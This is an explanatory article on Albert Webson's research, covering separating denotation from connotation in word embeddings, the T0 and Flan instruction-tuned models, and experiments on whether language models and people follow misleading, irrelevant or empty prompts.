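# Albert Webson's research on prompts, instruction tuning and emergent misalignment

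## Albert Webson's career and his early study of word meaning

Albert Webson is a computer scientist who studies how language models respond to instructions and what they learn from training. A language model is a program that has learned to predict which words come next from a very large body of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Webson helped build some of the first models that carry out new tasks from written instructions, and at about the same time he ran experiments on whether such models understand the instructions. He later co-wrote research on how flaws in training can lead to wider misbehaviour.

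### Career and research programme

In *Albert Webson*, his speaker page on the conference-talk site Underline, Webson calls himself "a CS PhD and a philosophy MA" at Brown University and names Ellie Pavlick as his adviser. Pavlick's lab builds and studies computational models of language, often with philosophers and cognitive scientists, according to her faculty page, *Ellie Pavlick*.

Webson gives no year for either degree, so his career has to be dated from the affiliations on his papers. *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (Webson, Loo and colleagues, 2023) still placed him in Brown's departments of computer science and philosophy in January 2023. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023), a March 2023 study of how single training examples change a model, notes that he did his part during an internship at Google Research. *In-context Learning Generalizes,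 But Not Always Robustly* (Mueller, Webson and colleagues, 2023) lists him at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. That paper was posted in November 2023 and revised in April 2024, so he had moved by April 2024 at the latest.

Publication lists show some of Webson's work at Google. The bibliography page *Albert Webson* on dblp includes the Flan models, a study of Google's Gemini models in medicine and a 2024 study of dangerous capabilities, and Hugging Face's *Albert Webson* adds the first general Gemini report. The author lists are so long that his name on them shows he took part but little about what he did. The only evidence that he moved to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, is the publication list *Albert Webson* on the site CSAuthors, which includes Anthropic's November 2025 paper on reward hacking. That credit doesn't establish his start date or his job.

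In his conference biography, Webson writes that he uses developmental psychology and comparative cognition (the study of how different animal species think) to work out which tests would measure how far language models "really understand language". These fields suit the purpose because infants and crows cannot explain what they know, so psychologists have learned to design tasks that a subject will fail if it relies on a simple trick. Webson wants both behavioural tests, which examine what a model does, and representational tests, which examine the numbers inside it. In the biography, he also describes himself as a co-first author of T0, a model trained on hundreds of hand-written prompts, and as "a critic of my own work", since he was at the conference to argue that even T0 fell far short of human understanding.

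### Prompts and natural language inference

A few terms recur in nearly everything Webson has written. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict words. For years, engineers usually adapted a pretrained model to a particular task by fine-tuning it, which means showing it labelled examples of the task and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until its answers match the labels. A prompt is the text that someone gives to a model, and it allows another approach because it can describe the task in words. In a zero-shot test the model gets no labelled examples of the task, and in a few-shot test it gets a handful. Those examples may be used for a short round of fine-tuning or included in the prompt. As Mueller and colleagues point out, including them in the prompt does not change the model's weights.

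Webson's favourite test task is natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, begin with this pair from a standard dataset:

- Premise: "No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet."
- Hypothesis: "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq."

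The premise does not entail the hypothesis, so the correct label is "non-entailment". Every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so a system that only counted shared words would get the pair wrong. Webson and Pavlick ask the reader to imagine a person who sees the two sentences, must answer 0 or 1, and earns a reward for a correct answer. Without further explanation, the person would need many tries to work out the task. Someone who reads the question "Given that [premise], is it definitely correct that [hypothesis]?" can answer at once.

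That question, with its two slots, is a template, meaning fixed wording into which a program inserts each example. The experimenter also chooses target words to count as answers, here "yes" for entailment and "no" for non-entailment, and checks which of them the model assigns the higher probability. In Webson and Pavlick's study, a "prompt" is one template together with one set of target words. Webson's later experiments test whether a model benefits from the question for the same reason a person does.

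### Denotation and connotation

Before he turned to prompts, Webson worked on the meaning of single words and short phrases. Webson, Chen and colleagues (2020) wrote *Are "Undocumented Workers" the Same as "Illegal Aliens"?* for the language-processing conference EMNLP. The paper starts from the observation that the two phrases in its title refer to the same people, but a listener can usually guess a speaker's politics from which one they use.

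An expression's denotation is what it refers to, and its connotation is the attitude or association it carries. The Language Portal of Canada's *connotation and denotation* illustrates the difference with three descriptions of the same group in a city: "vagrants" is negative, "people with no fixed address" is neutral and "homeless" is positive.

The distinction has a long history in philosophy. In 1892, Gottlob Frege argued from pairs of sentences like "Undocumented workers are undocumented workers" and "Undocumented workers are illegal aliens". If the two phrases refer to the same people, both sentences are true in the same circumstances, yet they clearly differ in meaning. Frege concluded that meaning has two components, the reference and the way an expression presents it, which he called sense. Later philosophers disagreed about which component matters more. Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke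 emphasized the thing in the world to which a word is causally linked, whatever the speaker may have in mind, while defenders of conceptual role semantics emphasized the inferences that a concept allows. Two-Factor Semantics includes both components, and Webson and his co-authors set out to build a version of it in software, with a separate representation for each.

Language software of the period represented each word with a single word embedding, a list of numbers (300 in this study) that can be treated as a point in space. The program word2vec produces embeddings by adjusting the numbers until each word's list is good at predicting the words that appear near it in real text. Words used in similar contexts therefore end up close together. This works well for most vocabulary, placing "doctor" near "physician", for example. It causes trouble in politics because the words around a term depend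 on the speaker as well as the topic. A politician who says "death tax" will surround it with other phrases from the same party, and the embedding mixes information about topic and party without separating the two. Webson and colleagues found that the neighbours of "government-run healthcare" in news text clustered about as strongly by party as by policy. They warned that a search engine built on such embeddings could answer a query about "taxpayer-funded healthcare" with articles about "totalitarian" and "horror stories" as readily as with articles about "affordable healthcare".

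### Training two spaces against each other

To separate denotation from connotation, the researchers needed text with independent evidence of each. They used speeches in the United States Congress from 1981 to 2011, with the speaker's party as a proxy for connotation. For denotation, they searched the speeches for the short titles of bills. When a speech mentioned a bill, they assumed that it and the next three speeches were about that bill, and labelled every sentence in them accordingly. This gave them 381,847 sentences labelled with either one of 1,029 bill titles or one of 41 policy topics. They also used 5.7 million congressional sentences labelled only by party, and 3.2 million sentences from political news sites labelled only by whether the researchers classed the publisher as left, centre or right.

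The training then runs as follows.

1. Word2vec produces an ordinary embedding for every word. Phrases such as "estate tax" count as single words.
2. Two components, D and C, each turn the ordinary embedding into a new one. D is meant to keep denotation and drop connotation; C is meant to do the reverse. A sentence is represented by the average of its words.
3. Small neural networks called probes examine each new space. One probe tries to guess the bill or topic from a sentence's position, another tries to guess the party, and both keep training to guess as well as they can.
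4. D receives a penalty when the topic probe does badly, and a further penalty when the party probe's guess departs from even odds. C receives the mirror image of these penalties.
5. A last component tries to rebuild the original embedding from the two new ones, and D and C share a penalty for whatever it fails to recover.

Written out, the penalty on D is

*loss of D* = σ(error of the topic probe) + σ(gap between the party probe's guess and even odds)

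where σ squeezes each term into the range between 0 and 1, and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. This is adversarial training: the party probe looks for any remaining trace of party in D's space while D tries to leave it nothing to find. The rebuilding step guards against a cheap solution. Without it, as the researchers confirmed, D and C kept only the features that made the probes accurate and threw away the rest of each word's meaning.

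The results depended heavily on the strength of the probe. With a one-layer probe, training stabilized early and the party information seemed to be gone, but a four-layer probe could then read it as accurately as if no separation had taken place. The researchers therefore used four layers throughout. More generally, "removed" in this method can only mean that a probe of a given strength no longer finds the information.

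For text without bill or topic labels, Webson and his coauthors replaced the topic probe with word2vec's own task of predicting nearby words. They then counted as denotation whatever the party label could not explain. They conceded that Frege would work in the opposite direction, starting from reference and treating whatever remained as sense.

### What came apart

The main measurement is the share of a word's ten nearest neighbours that have the same label as the word. A word's party label is the party that uses it most, and its bill or topic label is the bill or topic in which it appears most. If the method works, neighbours in the denotation space should share a subject more often and a party less often than they did at the start. The table gives the results for strongly partisan words, which are those where a single party accounts for more than 70% of the uses.

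| Training text | Neighbours share | Original embedding | Denotation space | Connotation space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, bill labels | bill | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| | party | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| Congress, topic labels | topic | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| | party | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Congress, party labels only | bill | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| | party | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| News, party labels only | leaning | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

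With topic labels, the separation was substantial. The share of same-party neighbours in the denotation space fell from 76% to 59%, not far above the 50% expected if party played no role and the two parties' words were equally common. The separation clearly failed on the congressional text without subject labels, where the denotation space barely changed, although the connotation space became almost purely partisan. Randomly chosen words mostly shifted in the same directions but by smaller amounts, as expected if they are less partisan to begin with.

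However, words such as "hospital" and "nurse" can both belong to debates on health without sharing a denotation. For a closer test, Webson and colleagues used pairs with more or less the same referent, most of them from a leaked report by the Republican consultant Frank Luntz on which wordings help his party. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In the version with bill labels, the similarity between "estate tax" and "death tax" began at 0.89 and, as hoped, rose by 0.05 in the denotation space and fell by 0.76 in the connotation space.

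The results were weaker for the pair in the paper's title, "undocumented workers" and "illegal aliens". With bill labels, the changes were in the right direction but tiny, at +0.03 in denotation and −0.01 in connotation. With topic labels, the phrases moved the wrong way, growing less alike in denotation (−0.09) and more alike in connotation (+0.14). This may be partly because only 2,160 of the labelled sentences concerned immigration, compared with 45,815 on health. The versions without subject labels pushed the two phrases apart in connotation, by 1.28 in Congress and 0.20 in the news. Across all the pairs, the news version moved 10 of 11 in the right direction in each space, although its gains in denotation never exceeded 0.05 and several rounded to zero. The larger congressional version moved all 13 pairs in the right direction in connotation but only 5 in denotation.

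The method also does not try to isolate a good deal of the connotation words carry, because party is the only attitude it has labels for. The researchers acknowledge this simplification. The method would detect the contrast between "vagrants" and "homeless" only to the extent that Democrats and Republicans use the words differently, and it would miss contempt or tenderness that both parties express alike. Without subject labels, this remaining connotation ends up in the denotation space by construction. And because each word has just one embedding, the method can't distinguish a senator who quotes an opponent's phrase to mock it from one who means it.

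Finally, the researchers tested the embeddings by ranking news articles for 410 political search queries. With ordinary embeddings, 57% of the top results for right-leaning queries came from right-leaning outlets. With the denotation embeddings, the split was close to even, and a standard diversity score rose from 0.915 to 0.944. But on a sample of ten queries, the share of top-ten results that the researchers judged relevant fell from 78% to 37%. The gain in diversity is therefore hard to interpret, since a search engine that returns more unrelated articles may well look more balanced for that reason alone. Webson and colleagues suggested that real denotation labels for the news articles might improve the figures, but they had already tried automatic tools for identifying what words refer to and found the output too poor to use.

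## Instruction tuning: what T0 and Flan taught models to do

### Instruction tuning and its neighbours

A pretrained language model has learned to continue text, so it may not carry out a request. Given an exam question, it may write another question instead of an answer, because exam questions on web pages often follow one another. Instruction tuning trains such a model further on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction and paired with a correct response. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, define it as finetuning "on a collection of datasets described via instructions".

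Instruction tuning uses the same training procedure as ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model on a single task specialises it for that task, and every new task needs its own labelled examples. Instruction tuning is meant to prepare a model for tasks it has never trained on, so researchers evaluate it on held-out tasks, which are whole kinds of task that they keep out of the training data.

Instruction tuning requires someone to supply a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Large Language Models* (2026) outlines for engineers, people rank answers instead. A second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then adjusts the language model's weights so that its answers score well with the second model. This suits requests like a wedding toast, where most people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write one.

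T0 and the Flan models are several generations old, but instruction tuning is still used as an early stage of training, usually called supervised fine-tuning. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), the instruction-following version of the open model Olmo 3 goes through instruction tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) puts the instruction-tuning data for the smaller Olmo 3 at about 2.2 million examples, with OpenAI's GPT models among the sources. The same study includes experimental variants that go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, so instruction tuning isn't strictly necessary, though it is still the usual starting point. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, explains that supervised fine-tuning comes first because reinforcement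 learning can only strengthen attempts that a model already makes, and fine-tuning gets the answers into the right form.

### How volunteers built T0

T0 was developed in BigScience, a year-long project in which some 600 researchers studied large language models outside the big technology companies. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) started from a puzzle about GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model, which could do some tasks from a description alone although it had only learned to predict words. One influential explanation was that web text implicitly contains many tasks, such as pages of trivia questions with their answers. If so, deliberately training a much smaller model on tasks might give it the same ability.

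Webson shared first authorship with Victor Sanh, Colin Raffel and Stephen Bach. The paper's statement of contributions credits him with reviewing and selecting all the datasets, leading the analysis, co-managing the writing and designing the ablation studies, which remove one component to see how much it contributed. Raffel proposed the research direction and trained the models, while Sanh and Bach led the group that collected the prompts.

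Language researchers had already published hundreds of labelled datasets, but these were tables of fields and numbered labels that someone had to turn into requests. Thirty-six contributors at 24 institutions did this with a tool built for the purpose. According to *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), a contributor browsed a dataset, drafted a template, checked how it read on real examples, and recorded details such as the valid answers. The contributor then wrote more versions, ideally five to ten per dataset. Other contributors reviewed each prompt before it entered the shared collection.

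The main rule was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should understand the prompt. The organisers otherwise encouraged variety, since nobody knew what made a prompt effective. One template for detecting duplicate questions is written as if by a Quora administrator who wants to know whether to merge two posts. Other templates reverse the task, for example by giving an answer and asking for the question. By the time of the T0 paper, the collection, called the Public Pool of Prompts (P3), held 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets.

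The sentence pair about weapons in Iraq, familiar from Webson and Pavlick's study, also occurs in P3 and shows what a template does.

1. In the dataset RTE, the pair is a record with a premise (no weapons found yet), a hypothesis (weapons found) and the label 1.
2. One template, which the volunteers took from Webson and Pavlick, reads: "Given [premise] Is it guaranteed true that "[hypothesis]"? Yes or no?" A program puts the two sentences into the slots.
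3. The template comes with a list of target words, "Yes" and "No", numbered from 0. Label 1 therefore becomes "No".
4. The model reads the finished question, and whichever target word it gives the higher probability counts as its answer.

T0 was tested on RTE but not trained on it. The researchers sorted 62 datasets into 12 tasks and held out four of the tasks from training: NLI, sentence completion, coreference resolution (working out what a pronoun refers to) and word sense disambiguation (deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences). They held out NLI because most people can do it without training.

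The boundaries between tasks are debatable. T0's training data included paraphrase detection (judging whether two sentences mean the same thing), which is similar to entailment. Wei and colleagues dropped paraphrase data whenever they tested on NLI. The T0 researchers kept it, arguing that paraphrase holds in both directions, while entailment need only hold in one. One of them also checked two NLI datasets by hand and found that almost none of the entailed pairs were paraphrases.

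The researchers built T0 from T5+LM, a variant of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 with extra training on ordinary text prediction. They used this variant because T5's original pretraining teaches it to fill in missing pieces of text, which is not much like answering a prompt. They picked the final version of T0 using only its scores on the training tasks, so that no held-out example could influence the choice.

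### What T0 could do

For each held-out dataset, Webson and colleagues reported the median accuracy over all its prompts. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, though it was about a sixteenth of the size. On RTE, T0 reached 81.2%, compared with OpenAI's published figure of 63.5% for GPT-3. OpenAI's figure came from a single prompt and probably overstates GPT-3's accuracy. When the researchers ran what they took to be the same model on their own ten RTE prompts, the one with OpenAI's wording gave 58.8%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, barely better than guessing.

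The table shows median accuracy (%) on six of the held-out datasets for models trained with different numbers of prompts per dataset.

| Held-out dataset | Guessing | No prompted training (T5+LM) | 1 prompt | 5.7 prompts on average | 8 prompts on average (T0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (NLI) | 50 | 51.8 | 79.2 | 74.9 | 81.2 |
| CB (NLI) | 33 | 33.9 | 50.9 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| ANLI, round 1 (NLI) | 33 | 32.9 | 40.1 | 43.2 | 44.7 |
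| StoryCloze (sentence completion) | 50 | 48.9 | 93.0 | 95.9 | 94.7 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 25 | 27.7 | 33.3 | 35.2 | 33.7 |
| WiC (word sense) | 50 | 50.2 | 54.9 | 54.9 | 57.2 |

T0 beat GPT-3 on ANLI, a deliberately difficult NLI dataset, but scored only about 11 points above guessing. It lost to GPT-3 on two datasets, HellaSwag and Winogrande. On HellaSwag, the instructions seem to have hurt its performance. The task is to pick the best ending for a passage, which is close to what pretraining already teaches, and T0's median score rose from 33.7% to 57.9% when the researchers removed the instructions. Removing them made no real difference on Winogrande.

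On most of these datasets, a single prompt per training dataset brought most of the gain. Going from one prompt to an average of 5.7 raised the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread between differently worded prompts on 7. Increasing the average to eight, which added the turned-around tasks, narrowed the spread on 8 of the 11.

The effect of adding datasets is less clear. The researchers expanded the training mixture from 39 datasets to 49 and then 55. The paper's text reports that the median score rose on all five remaining NLI tests at each step, but in its full table of scores, RTE falls from 81.2% to 65.0% at the first expansion before rising to 84.8% at the second. Adding datasets did not reliably reduce sensitivity to wording.

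None of this training aimed to make the models truthful. T0++, the version trained on 55 datasets, answered "yes" when the researchers asked whether the earth is flat and whether vaccines cause autism. The researchers declined to claim that T0 succeeded because it understood its prompts, since Webson and Pavlick had shortly before published tests with misleading prompts that cast doubt on that explanation.

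In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman, Webson and colleagues (2022) extended P3 beyond English to 46 languages. They named the result xP3 and used it to tune two multilingual models, BLOOM and mT5, into BLOOMZ and mT0. Tuning on English tasks alone improved BLOOM's results on sentence completion in other languages by over 50%. Machine-translating the training prompts raised BLOOMZ's score by roughly four points on NLI questions that people had translated and lowered it by roughly four on the English versions.

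### More tasks, larger models and worked reasoning

Google's first instruction-tuned model of this kind, FLAN, appeared a month before T0, and the two studies got different results for small models. Wei and colleagues tuned a 137-billion-parameter model that beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets in tests without examples. In models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, however, tuning made performance on held-out tasks worse. They suggested that small models use all their capacity on the training tasks. Yet the T0 recipe improved even a 3-billion-parameter model, which reached 64.1% on RTE but stayed near chance on ANLI. The T0 researchers suggested that T5's different pretraining and their own more varied prompts might explain the difference, but they did not test either explanation.

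Webson then worked on Google's larger successor, Flan 2022. *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models*, by Hyung Won Chung and colleagues (2022), applied the new recipe to PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. *The Flan Collection*, by Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), examined the recipe's components, mostly on a 3-billion-parameter T5. The collection has 1,836 tasks, including the older FLAN data, P3 and a small set of problems with chain-of-thought answers, in which the reasoning comes before the result.

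To measure the effect of more tasks, Longpre and colleagues trained five sizes of T5 on random subsets, from eight tasks up to the full collection. Each doubling of the number of tasks raised accuracy on MMLU, a held-out exam in 57 subjects, by about the same amount, except in the smallest model, which peaked before the full set. Performance on tasks from the training data peaked at around 200 tasks and then fell slightly, though less in larger models. The researchers warn against simply counting tasks, because some sources of data helped much more than others.

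They then removed one ingredient at a time. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a held-out set of 23 difficult tasks, here with prompts that call for written-out reasoning. The first number in each cell is for prompts without worked examples and the second is for prompts with them.

| Training data for the 3-billion-parameter T5 | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard, with reasoning |
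|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 recipe | 50.3 / 52.4 | 33.9 / 35.2 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 12.0 |
| Without turned-around tasks | 41.7 / 41.2 | 15.7 / 13.0 |
| Without balancing of data sources | 45.4 / 45.8 | 13.8 / 15.4 |
| Without few-shot templates | 47.3 / 38.7 | 18.6 / 23.3 |
| P3 data instead | 46.1 / 34.1 | 23.4 / 26.1 |

Including worked reasoning in the training data roughly doubled or tripled scores on reasoning tests and helped a little on MMLU, which does not require it. The turned-around tasks that the T0 volunteers had allowed for variety mattered more than any other ingredient for zero-shot MMLU prompts. For few-shot MMLU prompts, only the few-shot templates mattered more. Training on a mixture of zero-shot and few-shot prompts improved both kinds of use in most tests. The abstract's "all settings" is a slight overstatement, because the model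 did slightly better on two sets of zero-shot reasoning problems when trained without few-shot templates.

The small Flan model also outscored OPT-IML, a 175-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model, by 52.4% to 47.1% on MMLU with examples. We can't attribute that gap to the tuning alone, because the two models also differed in architecture and pretraining. The comparison with P3 in the last row better isolates the effect of tuning because it uses the same base model.

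Longpre and colleagues left out human feedback data, partly because little of it was public. They noted that training on human feedback had worked well for open-ended requests but had somewhat worsened performance on traditional language tasks. They expected it to follow instruction tuning, as it does in the Olmo 3 pipeline.

### Flipped and unrelated labels

Google had PaLM both with and without Flan tuning, so its researchers could also check how the tuning changed a model's handling of ordinary words. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), including Webson, examined prompts that contain labelled examples. A model can recognise from the labels "positive" and "negative" that the task is to judge sentiment and rely on what it already knows, or it can work out from the examples which inputs go with which label. Both methods normally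 give the same answer.

The researchers first tested whether models follow the examples in a prompt or the usual meanings of the labels. They flipped the labels, so that every enthusiastic film review in the prompt was marked "negative", and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that sticks to the usual meanings keeps its high score, one that guesses gets about 50%, and one that follows the examples perfectly falls to 0%. The prompts had 16 examples per label, and each dataset supplied 100 test questions. Small models hardly changed their answers, but among the largest models, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 dropped from 90.3% to 22.5%, and PaLM fell as low as 31%.

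The second test used "foo" and "bar" as labels, so a model could infer the task only from the examples. Accuracy fell a lot for small models but very little for large ones.

Flan tuning had opposite effects in the two tests. With "foo" and "bar", the 8-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM beat the plain PaLM of the same size by 9.6 percentage points and nearly matched a model almost eight times larger. With flipped labels, no Flan-PaLM model scored below chance, even at 540 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves learning from examples but increases reliance on words' usual meanings even more. One would expect this, because "positive" almost always meant positive in the training data.

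The effect may not hold for every kind of instruction tuning. Text-davinci-002, which followed the flipped labels well, belongs to OpenAI's InstructGPT family and was also trained on instructions. The researchers left that family out of the comparison because they couldn't tell what else distinguished it from GPT-3, so the evidence for the effect comes from one family of models and one tuning recipe.

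Following flipped labels may also not be a strength. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) offers a theoretical account in which smaller models rely mainly on the most important features of the input, while larger ones use more features and are therefore more affected by noise.

Smaller models still did poorly on the test in 2025. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave an instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters eight labelled film reviews per prompt. Its accuracy was 92.5% with correct labels and 47.4% with flipped ones, so it neither kept to the usual meanings nor adopted the new ones. The Google study used more examples, 32, but Krishna Kumar cites later work in which even hundreds often failed to make small models switch to the flipped labels.

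## Whether models understand their prompts, and whether people are a fair standard

Many researchers assumed that prompts work because models understand them as instructions, and some, including GPT-3's developers, explicitly argued for this. Webson and Pavlick challenged the assumption in a study that appeared at NAACL, a language-processing conference, in 2022.

1. A person who understands an instruction does better on a reasonably easy task with a good instruction than with a misleading one, an irrelevant one or none at all.
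2. Language models often do about as well with misleading or irrelevant instructions as with good ones.
3. Language models therefore probably do not use instructions the way people do.

The 2022 experiments all concern the second premise. Webson and Pavlick assumed the first, and Webson did not test it until a year later.

### Good, bad and empty instructions

The researchers wrote more than 30 templates for NLI, in five categories:

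- Instructive templates describe the task properly, as in "Are we justified in saying that [hypothesis]?"
- Moderately misleading templates describe a related task, such as judging whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise.
- Extremely misleading templates describe an unrelated task, such as deciding whether the text is sports news.
- Irrelevant templates put a stray remark between the two sentences, for example that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.
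- Empty templates contain only the premise and the hypothesis.

A model that obeyed a misleading template, such as one asking whether one sentence paraphrases another, would do badly at natural language inference. One of the researchers checked 30 training pairs by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase.

The templates, combined with 13 sets of target words, made over 390 prompts. Webson and Pavlick wrote them before running the evaluations, so they could not adjust the wording to suit the results. They tested models ranging from ALBERT (235 million parameters) to GPT-3 (175 billion), including T5+LM with and without T0's instruction tuning. They used between 0 and 256 labelled examples, putting GPT-3's in the prompt and training the other models on theirs.

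The table shows where instructive templates gave significantly higher accuracy on the NLI dataset RTE than each of the other categories.

| Model | Labelled examples | Better than moderately misleading? | Better than extremely misleading? | Better than irrelevant? | Better than empty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, 3 billion | 0 | no | no | no | yes |
| T0, 11 billion | 0 | no | yes | yes | yes |
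| T0++, 11 billion | 0 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ALBERT, 235 million | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T5+LM, 770 million | 4–256 | no | no | no | no |
| T5+LM, 3 billion | 4–256 | yes | no | no | yes |
| T0, 3 billion | 4–256 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T5+LM, 11 billion | 16 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| T0, 11 billion | 16 | no | yes | no | yes |
| T0++, 11 billion | 16 | yes | no | no | yes |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | 16 | no | no | no | yes |

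Once a model had a few labelled examples, an irrelevant prompt, such as a remark about fish stock, worked about as well as a proper description of the task. Webson and Pavlick base their argument on how small the gaps were, because the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that two prompts work equally well. The results for misleading templates were less consistent across models. T0 did better with the moderately misleading ones, ALBERT and the 3-billion-parameter T5+LM did better with the extreme ones, and GPT-3 did about equally well with both.

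Nearly every model did far worse with empty templates, so having some text in the prompt helped. ALBERT, which can fill in a blank anywhere in a text, was an exception. When an empty template put the blank for the answer between the two sentences, ALBERT learned nearly as fast after 32 examples as it did with an average instructive template.

The best evidence that models understand their prompts comes from T0++, which did better with instructive templates than with any other category when it had no labelled examples. However, some of its scores with bad templates were suspiciously high. When the template asked whether the text was grammatically correct, T0++ scored 78% on NLI, the same as with "Are we justified in saying". Every sentence in RTE is grammatical, so a model judging grammar would have answered "yes" each time and scored 52.7%. T0++ scored 72% when the template contained a complaint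 about Middle English inflections instead of an instruction.

### The pull of "yes" and "no"

Webson and Pavlick then kept the template fixed and changed the target words. Using ALBERT's best template and 32 examples, they swapped "yes" and "no", so that "no" meant entailment. The swap lowered median accuracy by 22.2 percentage points, a much bigger effect than any they had found from changing the category of template.

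The models' difficulty with reversed labels is, on its own, evidence that they are sensitive to what words mean. But they also learned much more slowly with "agree" and "disagree", which mean nearly the same as "yes" and "no" here, and the gap closed only at 256 examples.

The target words could also matter more than the rest of the prompt. The smaller T0 learned faster from a template that asked whether the paragraph began with "the", with "yes" and "no" as the answers, than from one that asked a proper NLI question with "cat" and "dog" as the answers. One would expect the opposite of people, since they only have to notice that "cat" goes with entailment. Webson and Pavlick cite an experiment in which adults learned an arbitrary pairing of quantities with shapes to 60% accuracy in 18 trials, without verbal instructions. With arbitrary target words, many models had trouble reaching 60% after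 64 examples.

### Competence and compliance

Accuracy is an indirect measure of understanding. Someone who understands a good instruction may still score the same with it as with a useless one, either because the task is too hard for them or because they ignore the instruction. Webson and Pavlick discuss both possibilities, which they call a lack of competence and a lack of compliance.

In zero-shot tests, the models without instruction tuning all scored barely above chance, so their equal scores with good and bad templates are not evidence of whether they understood the prompts. The study therefore relies mainly on few-shot tests, in which the models could do the task. A sceptic might reply that the models never judge entailment and only pick up on clues such as shared words, in which case the meaning of an NLI instruction could not affect their answers. But Webson and Pavlick report that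 their models did reasonably well on HANS, a dataset designed to expose such shortcuts, without training on it.

On compliance, they point out that a model that ignored its prompts would do equally well with every category of prompt. Most of the models did not, so the text made some difference, even if its meaning often didn't. This reply is weaker for GPT-3, for which the only significant difference was between some text and none. A model that treated any intervening sentence as a cue to answer would produce the same result.

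A milder version of the objection is that models partly understand the instruction but rely on surface clues because these are easier to use. Webson and Pavlick answer that the clues alone cannot explain why some templates worked better, because all the templates came with the same training examples and therefore the same clues. They accept that the wording and the clues may interact. For instance, punctuation had a large effect with irrelevant templates and a much smaller effect with instructive ones.

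In their view, a model that understands its prompts must do better with good prompts than with bad ones, but doing better does not prove that it understands them. The zero-shot success of T0++ is therefore encouraging but not decisive evidence of understanding.

Relying on few-shot tests is a weakness, however, because the examples are labeled for NLI whatever question the template contains. A learner who understood a misleading question perfectly would therefore soon have good reason to disregard it. To know how much this matters, we need to know what people do in the same position.

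### What people do with the same prompts

In 2023, Webson, Pavlick and colleagues gave the prompts to people. They collected 597 responses through Amazon's crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and discarded 93 from participants who finished in under about 33 seconds. Each of the 194 test items was one sentence pair in one template, and at least three people answered each item. Each participant answered only one test item, so that earlier questions could not reveal the task, and then four control questions.

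For the misleading templates, the researchers chose sentence pairs for which the literal question and NLI have opposite answers. In one item, the passage explains that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The template asks whether the passage has lots of words in common with the next sentence, "A Female rabbit is called a buck". The literal answer is "yes", because nearly all the words match, but the NLI answer is "no", because the passage contradicts the sentence. Each answer therefore shows which question the participant was answering, provided they could do both tasks. The researchers used control questions to check this, and the results hardly changed when they counted only the 384 people who made no mistakes on the NLI controls.

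The models were T0++, Flan-T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table gives NLI accuracy for two of the templates. For the misleading one, a low score means the participant or model followed its instruction.

| Template | People | T0++ | Flan-T5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant: complaint about Middle English | 79% | 83% | 83% | 67% | 75% |
| Misleading: "Does the above have the same meaning as" | 0% | 100% | 60% | 60% | 100% |

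People given an irrelevant remark ignored it and did NLI, much as the models did but more consistently. When the instruction was misleading, people mostly followed it, while T0++, Flan-T5 and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5 tended to do NLI anyway. GPT-4 was closer to people on the misleading templates overall, but its scores varied widely between templates, and it never followed the instruction on the one in the table. Each model's score on a misleading template comes from only five items.

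Webson and colleagues withdrew the part of the 2022 argument about irrelevant instructions and now called models' tendency to do well with them "likely more a feature than a bug". People can also do well at NLI without a relevant instruction, so it is not strange that models can. The part about misleading instructions still held, because people did much worse at NLI with these and most of the models did not. People also did better with instructions than with empty templates, as the first premise predicts.

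It isn't clear how far the result for irrelevant text extends beyond NLI. The irrelevant templates put the hypothesis in quotation marks and follow it with a question mark, so a reader who must choose "Yes" or "No" has few other ways to interpret the task. The researchers acknowledge that NLI may be a more natural default than a task like judging sentiment. Some crowdworkers may also have encountered NLI in earlier studies. In a small pilot, 29 people who reported no such experience followed misleading instructions more strictly than an unscreened group had, which if anything would widen the gap between people and models.

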